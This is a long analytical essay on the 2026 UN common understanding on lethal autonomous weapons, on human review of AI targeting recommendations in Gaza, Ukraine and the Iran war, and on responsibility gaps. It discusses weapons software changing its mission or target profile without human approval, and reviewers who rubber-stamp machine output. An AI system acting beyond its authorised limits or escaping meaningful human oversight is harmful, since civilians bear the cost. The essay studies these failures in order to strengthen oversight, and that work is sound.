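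Delegates also disagreed over whether the definition should cover components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, or components that together "can" do so. Israel preferred "to", which ties the components more closely to that function. Britain wanted "can", and Norway, Canada, Japan and South Africa agreed. The British side largely won. Hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose. The chair then invited comments, and the UN transcript shows that only Türkiye spoke, about other paragraphs, so the statement is a fairly good guide to what the group meant. Under that reading, a government cannot exempt an armed drone by calling it a reconnaissance aircraft.

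The definition also depends on who picks the target. A commander is using a LAWS if they give the weapon a category, such as enemy tanks, and let the software decide which ones to attack, but not if they pick out a specific target or group of targets. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that personnel had identified. Earlier in the week, Norway's delegate had given the examples of a vehicle with a known licence plate and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a group in this sense, even if the commander had chosen each of them.

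Some states wanted to narrow this exemption by requiring the commander to determine the moment or circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Israel objected that the critical human judgement is complete once a person has chosen the target. China said that weapons triggered by their victims have existed since the First World War and that nobody can determine in advance when they will go off, so the addition would cover many weapons that are not autonomous. Singapore thought that an operator could anticipate circumstances but never determine them. The chair's closing explanation mentions only the choice of target. If that is all the exemption requires, an army could send a munition after one particular lorry and let it search a city for hours without the text applying.

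Sari's main criticism is that the definition is too broad in another way. "Functionally integrated" meant that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. "Operating together" is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change from hour to hour. Sari argues that nobody could say in advance which combination is the weapon, and that equipment that is not a weapon might need a legal review because it could feed data into an attack.

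The chair had told delegates that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms that they understood differently. Sari reasonably doubts this, because components that a weapon needs to function are normally designed for it, while components that happen to operate together need not be. But Sari accepts that a wide definition is not necessarily a flaw. It might cover some of the targeting software that a narrow definition leaves out, at least where that software passes targets to a weapon without a person in between. The uncertainty would be a bigger problem if a treaty used the same words, since states would then have to know exactly what they had to review.

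### What the text prohibits

The December draft prohibited the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. It also prohibited using any LAWS to attack civilians. The adopted report keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL, according to Human Rights Watch. Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32 among those that use "must", so "it is prohibited" seems to have become "must not". These paragraphs add no obligations beyond existing law.

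The clause on effects would have been more useful in practice. It prohibited using a LAWS if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC had urged delegates to keep it. On 2 September Israel proposed keeping only the word "limited". Its delegate argued that IHL requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm, using the information available before an attack, but does not require a weapon's effects to be foreseen for its use to be lawful. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already required states to use LAWS lawfully. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

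The treaty wording supports Israel's position. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and that provision does not mention anticipation. In practice, though, it is hard to see how anyone could limit effects they cannot anticipate, or weigh expected civilian harm without a specific expectation of it. The American point is also correct as far as it goes, because an attack with uncontrollable effects remains unlawful without the clause. But the clause gave a commander or military lawyer a question to ask about a particular weapon on a particular day, which a general duty to obey the law does not.

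The ban on making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that have no lawful use was removed one day later, on 3 September. In December it had allowed states to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" risked watering down existing obligations. The paragraph could return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium immediately said they regretted the removal, according to the United Nations transcript, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of such weapons being diverted to others. The adopted report therefore restricts how a state may use such weapons but includes no ban on building or selling them.

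### Control and human judgement

In December the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The summer drafts dropped "context-appropriate", and the adopted version is "control and human judgement", so "human" no longer qualifies both nouns. The chair later presented the phrase in that order to a preparatory meeting. Human Rights Watch (2026) had strongly recommended attaching "human" to both nouns.

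Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that argued for keeping the old word order, and Hankyoreh 21 names the United States among those that wanted it changed. Opponents of the new order objected that a machine might exercise "control" on its own. In September 2025, Pakistan had explained human judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. It described human control as the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target.

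The change could matter for a weapon that a person has judged carefully but can no longer influence. Such a weapon lacks human control under Pakistan's definition. Under the adopted wording, a government could argue that a software limit or an automatic shutdown provides the control and the commander's decision to launch provides the judgement. Most states would probably accept a limit that a person has set. The argument becomes dangerous only if the software can set or change its own limits. Human Rights Watch's summary of the result refers to "human control and judgment", as if the order made no difference.

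The adopted report requires control and human judgement. It probably uses "must" for this requirement, since Türkiye's list includes paragraph 34, where the requirement appears to have ended up after the numbering shifted in the last two days. The list omits the practical measures in paragraph 36, so they may well still use "should", as they did in December.

Under the December measures, states should keep a responsible chain of command and have a person assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should ensure the software cannot significantly alter the mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.

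The references to ethics and to the number of engagements are gone. Deactivation is not among the deletions that Hankyoreh 21 reported, so it probably survives in some form. It is less clear what happened to the rule on altering the mission. Hankyoreh 21 reported it missing from the published text, but a few hours before the adoption, Türkiye interpreted paragraph 36(d) as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had previously authorised, including for navigation and self-protection. The group may have cut the rule that same night, or kept a version too weak for the magazine to count. The lettering doesn't settle the question, because the same rule had been 37(d) the day before.

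The range of law covered also shrank. The December draft required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", but Human Rights Watch says the adopted report covers only IHL. The chair described the standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could be a little wider. Panama had argued during the session that IHL is not the only branch of law that applies in war, and supporters of a wider reference had human rights law in mind. This matters most outside ordinary combat, for instance when soldiers with autonomous weapons do police work, where human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

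### Review, testing and training

Legal review is the only duty whose verb clearly became stronger. Under the December text, states "should" determine whether international law would prohibit a new LAWS. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes such reviews compulsory for its parties. The September text uses "must", but the chair reworded the paragraph to accommodate states with different obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. A party to the Protocol therefore gains no new duty, and a state outside it can claim that it gains none either.

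Stop Killer Robots had also asked the group to tighten the rule on modifications by removing the word "significant", so that more changes would need a new check, but the group removed the whole rule. This is a serious gap for weapons that run on software, because an update can change what a drone treats as a target without changing anything an inspector could see. States can still review an update under Article 36 if they regard the result as a new weapon, but they will not all agree on which updates meet that test.

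Under the December draft, states were to conduct realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, and reduce both unintended bias and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The July draft called for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", according to the ICRC's summary. The version of 3 September required states to ensure only that people *can* understand a weapon's use and effects, not that they do. The chair explained, correctly, that understanding is difficult to ensure. But a state could meet the new requirement with good test reports and a clear manual, even if the commander never read the manual.

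The fight over predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability was the sharpest of the week. These terms do not appear in the December draft, so for once the critics were not attacking wording that everyone had tolerated for months. Russia, India and Israel said on 2 September that the meaning of terms such as explainability and traceability was unclear. The next day a representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions:

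- **Predictability** means reliably anticipating a system's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions.
- **Traceability** means recording, preserving and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Explainability** means understanding these things and its performance in foreseeable conditions of use.

Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan answered, correctly, that nobody was asking for it. The July draft had required only that the functions be "adequately predictable and reliable". Italy argued that understanding how a system reaches its results helps people find bias and prevent unintended attacks. All four terms still disappeared from the text. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the session, told Hankyoreh 21 that this weakens the basis for finding out what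 went wrong after an accident.

### What the word "must" commits a state to

The report is not a treaty that a state can breach. In a statement before the adoption, Türkiye also tried to limit what others could later build on it. Türkiye said that every "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state has accepted them. It also said that joining the consensus does not concede that the paragraphs are customary law, that the references to control do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of use, and that nothing obliges a state to share source code or training data. Türkiye repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

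Türkiye's reading does not bind the other 127 parties, but any state that later wants to deny that the report shows agreement on the law can cite it. A lawyer who cites a "must" from the report will have to explain why the word means more than Türkiye said it did, given that Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding.

Austria's complaint about late deletions deserves some sympathy. On 3 September Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis", Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable, and Belgium said that "the only way to build from here is up". More deletions followed within a day and a half, and none of these states blocked the report. But the draft's critics had not broken any formal promise. The first page of the December draft stated that nothing was agreed until everything was, and the consensus rule rewards states that wait until the end to make their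 demands. Austria itself called the common understanding "no minor feat".

### Two rules the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC considered the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, but proposed two rules that go beyond existing law. One would prohibit developing and using LAWS that react to the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The other would limit LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

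The ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of violations. The risk extends to wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Such weapons could also spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of software trained to recognise fighters with rifles. The software may instead have learned to recognise people holding something long and thin, and might then attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutches.

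The December draft had a similar rule on military objects, but it said only "military objects", which is less exact than "by nature". The chair had removed it by July. The rule on people would have been new to the 2025 and 2026 drafts. Neither addition had much of a chance in a week when several governments were striking out anything that seemed to go beyond existing IHL.

### A loitering munition, clause by clause

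Suppose an army buys a loitering munition with a camera, one explosive warhead and software that searches for tracked armoured vehicles. A commander sends it over an area of 12 by 8 kilometres for at most 90 minutes. The area is mostly farmland, with one village. A crew member can abort the attack by radio, but nobody watches the video continuously.

The munition is a LAWS because the commander has chosen a type of vehicle and the software chooses which one to hit. It would still be a LAWS if the army had bought it for reconnaissance. If the commander had instead chosen four particular tanks on the northern road, paragraph 25 would probably not have covered this use, although the munition and the risk to farms along the road would be the same.

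The army must conduct a legal review before it first uses the munition, to the extent that its state has such a duty. Testers should find out whether the software confuses armour with tracked excavators or combine harvesters. Its users must be able to understand the munition's likely effects, and the crew needs training. The text sets no maximum rate of misidentification. The July draft did not set one either, but it required adequate reliability, which would have obliged the army to justify the rate it accepted.

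The remaining prohibitions do not cover the munition, because it is not inherently indiscriminate, has an ordinary warhead and is not aimed at civilians. The commander still has to decide before launch whether an attack anywhere in those 96 square kilometres, at any time in those 90 minutes, would be proportionate. The December and July drafts would have barred the launch if the commander could not anticipate the effects well enough to decide. Existing IHL arguably bars it too, though Israel's delegate might disagree.

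The limits on target, area and time are all forms of control, and the single warhead limits the number of attacks even without a rule. The commander has also exercised judgement. On most readings, this is enough to meet what the text asks for on control and human judgement when the weapon is used over open farmland. But if the army made the area four times as large and doubled the flight time, no paragraph in the text would clearly change this conclusion.

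Suppose that in the 70th minute a tank drives into the village and parks beside a clinic. International humanitarian law requires the attackers to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but nobody is watching, so nobody would notice. The radio link would allow an abort, but the report does not clearly require a person to be ready to order one, and Türkiye put on record that it sees no such requirement.

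Ten minutes later the software follows another tank two kilometres beyond the edge of the search area. The commander has considered the risk to people inside the area but not to anyone living beyond it. The December draft said that states should prevent significant changes of this kind from happening without human intervention. The July draft required a person to make or approve them. Even Türkiye's reading protects only functions within the authorised parameters, and this is outside them. If Hankyoreh 21 is right about the final wording, the text no longer has a specific rule on such changes.

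A month later the manufacturer sends an update that adds lorries to the target profile. The earlier drafts called for a new review. Under the adopted text, the army can install the update without a review unless its own rules or Article 36 require one. The original munition would have satisfied both of the ICRC's proposed rules. Its profile represents vehicles, even though it kills the people inside them, and tanks are military by nature. The update would break the rule on military objects, because most lorries become military only through their use. An update that added people carrying rifles would break both rules. The adopted report would allow either update, provided the army could use the munition in compliance with IHL.

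## Whether a person who approves machine recommendations is overseeing them

Suppose the army reprograms its loitering munition to send an operator a picture of each tank it finds and attack only if the operator taps "approve". Because an operator intervenes, the munition is no longer a LAWS under the Geneva text. A headquarters program that draws up target lists for officers to sign isn't one either. But if the operator taps "approve" every time without studying the picture, the village is in about as much danger as before.

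Military writers describe such arrangements by the person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target:

- **In the loop:** the system cannot attack until a person approves.
- **On the loop:** the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Out of the loop:** the system attacks by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it.

Decision-support systems keep a person in the loop. The crew of a ship's close-in gun is usually on the loop, and the sailors who laid a sea mine are out of it. The phrase "in the loop" describes who gives permission, not how much that person knows or how long they have to decide. A gun crew watching one radar screen may therefore oversee its weapon better than an officer who approves 300 targets in a shift.

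A person who approves machine recommendations is overseeing them only if they have enough time to examine each case and some information that does not come from the system. They must also be able to recognise a bad recommendation, and have the authority to refuse it without damaging their career. A coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to guarantee operators "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Time and information are of limited use, though, if superiors count strikes and ask for an explanation only when an officer refuses one, because the officer will learn to approve them.

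### Experiments on people who review AI advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

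Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds where they could. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate background, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people more deferential than none. But these figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

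In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

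Those percentages understate the problem, because the trials appear to include many in which the AI was right. The better figures for a reviewer facing a bad recommendation are the predicted rates for wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences between the groups, which were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also counted about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. This figure is hard to interpret. The number of trials counted this way is close to the total for all easy rounds with AI advice, so it probably includes people who kept an answer that already agreed with the AI. The researchers say they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

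The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT was widely known. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but not for every factor that leads someone to attend West Point.

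The task was also easier than reviewing a target list. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer working through a list sees the machine's answer first. Participants also did not have to review hundreds of cases while tired. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

Better software may not stop reviewers from approving recommendations too readily. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

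### The Patriot accidents of 2003

In 2003 two friendly-fire accidents involving the American Patriot air-defence missile killed three people. The Patriot's automated tracking failed, as did its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

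Experiments on individuals miss the influence of a unit's procedures. An operator can be sceptical by temperament and still defer to the machine because those procedures require it. If procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the problem to senior officers rather than to the operator's psychology. Retraining the operator would then not fix the main problem.

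### AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

#### Gaza and Ukraine

The best-known dispute about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

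Kahn and colleagues think the account of reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, however, relies on reports that operators often treated the system's recommendations as if they were human decisions. Both could be true. If commanders decide in advance what level of confidence is enough, they have made the most important judgement before a reviewer sees a name, however long the review takes. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the evidence is mostly anonymous testimony and official denials.

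Ukraine's systems have received less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues report that its forces use Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. This description does not cover how carefully officers check the recommendations.

#### The American Maven system

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage. One early use was the October 2019 raid in Syria that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military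 rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

A person decided on that attack, so the commander was in the loop. The software drew attention to a vehicle that might otherwise have passed unnoticed. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven has reduced civilian harm. The stronger suggestion in the article's title needs more care, because deaths can rise for unrelated reasons after a military adopts new software.

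Official statements about the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, emphasise speed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) collects several. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described going from identifying a target to attacking it "all from one system". The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. According to Just Security, the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court declaration that a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

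That is an average of one target every 2.9 minutes, day and night. The figure doesn't measure how long each review took, because many people work in parallel and analysts had prepared some of the targets years earlier. But Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues report that in exercises before the war, an American corps using it needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

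President Trump told Time magazine that a human would always make lethal decisions, according to Good Morning America (2026). Congress could not confirm that this was happening. When NOTUS asked whether a person always approves strikes, Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have "that kind of fidelity" (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*).

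#### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

The US government has not directly accepted responsibility, and as of 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Klare describes a preliminary assessment by Central Command, which found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. In September a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts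 cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

The rest comes mainly from people who spoke anonymously, and their accounts differ on the role of AI:

- Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a human one.
- Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the target-development software.
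- The Los Angeles Times reported that investigators had found a missed note from an analyst and systems that did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

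These accounts can all be true. Analysts may have listed the site as military years ago, and Maven may then have recommended it from that list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said reviewers would normally check such a target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But reviewers with outdated information and no older images for comparison had little reason to doubt the target. If so, the review failed because the reviewers lacked information, regardless of how much time they had. If CNN's sources are right, however, the people running the process received the warning and put speed first.

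Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided this mistake, since even a scan of business listings turned up the school. This is plausible, and a good reason to use AI to look for evidence against striking a target as well as to find targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and moved in that direction by using AI more to verify intelligence.

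### How volume and review time change the harm

This example uses invented figures to show how speed affects a review. Twenty reviewers work 500 minutes each, or 10,000 minutes in total. Their software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewers catch 80% of the errors if they spend ten minutes on each recommendation, 60% if they spend five and 30% if they spend two.

The number of wrong targets that the reviewers approve is

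*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of recommendations, *e* the error rate and *c* the share of errors caught. With ten minutes each, the reviewers approve 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 10 wrong targets. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the staff use the time they save to review more recommendations.

| Minutes per recommendation | Errors caught | Wrong approvals per 1,000 | Recommendations reviewed | Total wrong approvals |
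|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 60% | 20 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 2 | 30% | 35 | 5,000 | 175 |

Five times as many recommendations produce 17.5 times as many wrong approvals, because reviewers have more errors to catch and less time for each one. Halving the software's error rate would reduce the last total from 175 to about 88. If the reviewers then trusted the better software more and caught only 15% of its errors, the total would rise to about 106.

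The example's 5% error rate may be too high or too low for a modern system. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly only 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security. Those tests are old and measured object recognition, which is only one step in choosing a target. The example also gives all errors equal weight, although one wrong target may be an empty warehouse and another a school.

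### Possible remedies

The West Point results give some support for training, but the 2023 survey suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people more deferential. Useful training would probably include practice at rejecting bad recommendations under realistic time pressure. None of the US Senate bills on military AI that Just Security reviewed in 2026 describes what effective training should contain or how it should address automation bias.

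Interface design can help by making reviewers assess the output themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to question and independently verify an output, while explanations that were simplistic or hard to follow could increase misplaced trust. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as in the experiment. This takes longer, and the delay is partly intended. On-screen warnings are less reliable, at least if CNN's sources are right about the alerts before Minab.

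A second reviewer helps only if they can find errors the first one missed. In the last row of the table, a second person who independently caught 30% of the remaining errors would reduce wrong approvals from 175 to about 123, but the army would need twice as many reviewers to keep two minutes for each check. If both reviewers used the same outdated map, the second would miss the school too.

A bipartisan bill in the US Congress would require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, except in missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule would help catch errors that the software introduces. But an old intelligence file is also a non-AI source, so the bill would need to require current information as well.

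Limits on tempo address the problem most directly. In the example, going back from 5,000 recommendations to 1,000 avoids 165 wrong approvals. The military objection is that a slower force gives the enemy time to recover or strike first. That can be decisive in missile defence or in the first hours of a war, but it matters much less later. By July, according to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", so the lack of a victory was evidently not due to a shortage of recommendations. The Senate bills do not specify how much time a reviewer needs.

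Other proposals concern what happens after a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticised the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without such checks, an army cannot know the error rate or the share of errors its reviewers catch, so it can only guess whether the other remedies work. The US has been cutting resources for this work, according to Just Security.

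### The risk of false assurance

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some critics go further and argue that requiring human approval can do harm, because it lets a government say that a person made the decision and can leave the blame with an operator who had no real chance to find the error. It may also encourage commanders to accept weaker software or a faster pace because they expect the approver to catch mistakes.

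The table gives some support to this argument. Without reviewers, 1,000 recommendations would produce 50 wrong strikes, while 5,000 recommendations with hurried reviewers produce 175. If the reviewers' presence persuades the army to accept the larger number of recommendations, adding them has made the outcome worse.

That is a reason to set standards for the review rather than abolish it. At a fixed volume, even the two-minute reviewers stop 30% of the errors, and the law requires a person to make the judgement and answer for it. But a rule that requires only a person's approval is weak, because an army can comply with it however hurried the reviewer is. A better rule would also require the army to test its reviewers, for example by inserting known errors into the list and recording how many they catch. If they caught only 5%, the army could no longer honestly describe their approvals as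 oversight.

### What states have said at the UN

The UN has discussed decision-support systems mostly as part of military AI in general. In June 2025 the Secretary-General published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which summarises governments' views on the opportunities and risks of military AI. The Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares complained in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that international discussions had not sufficiently addressed AI in decisions about the use of force. It named two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel. The background note for a Security Council debate on AI did mention decision-support systems alongside AI-enabled weapons, according to the United Nations record.

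In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, as UNODA records. The United States and Russia opposed the resolution, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The exchanges took place in June 2026 without the United States, according to Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The United States has the most extensive publicly documented recent use of these systems. The exchanges were to produce a factual summary for the First Committee, not an agreed standard for human review.

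Iran has raised the subject as a party to the war. According to O'Connor, its ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council in November 2026 that rapid technological advances increase the risks of escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties. Darzi also said that technology should serve exclusively peaceful purposes. Taken literally, this would rule out all military decision-support systems, including any that Iran might want. It would give governments that intend to keep using such systems no guidance on how much review is enough.

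## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

The officer who approved a wrongful strike is easy to identify. The commander who set the pace of operations, the officials who bought the software and the company that wrote it are harder to hold accountable, and the law treats each of them differently.

### Five kinds of responsibility

Diplomats tend to say "accountability" for all of the following, but anyone who wants redress has to choose one and prove what it requires.

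- **Moral responsibility** is about who deserves blame. People usually deserve it for a harm if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that the harm might follow.
- **Individual criminal liability** requires proof of a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), the accused must normally have meant to cause the result or known that it would occur in the ordinary course of events.
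- **Command responsibility** makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes. The prosecutor must prove that subordinates committed a crime, that the commander had effective control over them and knew or should have known about it, and that the commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.
- **State responsibility** requires conduct that counts as the state's own and that breaches one of its obligations. Soldiers' conduct counts even when they exceed their orders. Nobody has to convict an individual first.
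- **Developer liability** is mostly a matter of national civil law. The claimant usually has to show that a product was defective or its maker careless, and that this caused the injury. Employees can also commit crimes by knowingly helping others commit them. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two executives to death because their firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and they knew its purpose. The ICC can try such people, but not companies.

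If a commander carelessly launches a weapon that kills a family, the commander may deserve blame and the state may owe compensation, even if no one has committed a crime that the ICC could try.

### The responsibility gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about learning machines in general. The argument runs roughly as follows:

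1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Some machines learn while they operate and change the rules they act on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything they will do.
3. So nobody has enough control over some of the things these machines do.
4. So nobody is responsible for those things.

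Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and asked who would be responsible.

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
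2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its designers, the commander and the weapon itself.
3. The designers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limits, because an autonomous system makes choices that they neither made nor foresaw.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander does not control which targets the weapon picks.
5. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
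6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Few people dispute the fifth premise. But Sparrow had in mind a machine much more independent than today's loitering munitions, so his argument applies only partly to them.

### How well the premises hold up

Matthias's second premise is true of fewer weapons than it may seem, because a weapon can use machine learning without continuing to learn after launch. If its software is fixed, testers can run that version thousands of times and measure how often it errs. They can then estimate how many vehicles it will mistake for tanks, though not which ones. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the law requires people to be able to predict and explain such weapons' choices in advance, and that they cannot fully do so. The first claim overstates the law, which requires attackers to do everything feasible.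 Matthias's premise is much stronger for weapons that keep learning after launch.

The usual reply to Matthias's first premise and Sparrow's fourth is that commanders answer for deploying systems they cannot predict. Someone who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bite even without knowing which child it will bite. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt defended a similar view of autonomous weapons in 2013. Sometimes the outcome is predictable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years ago, in which a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers, probably the first people to die this way. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the area selected for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." A commander who knows that can answer for the deaths, regardless of which drone killed which person.

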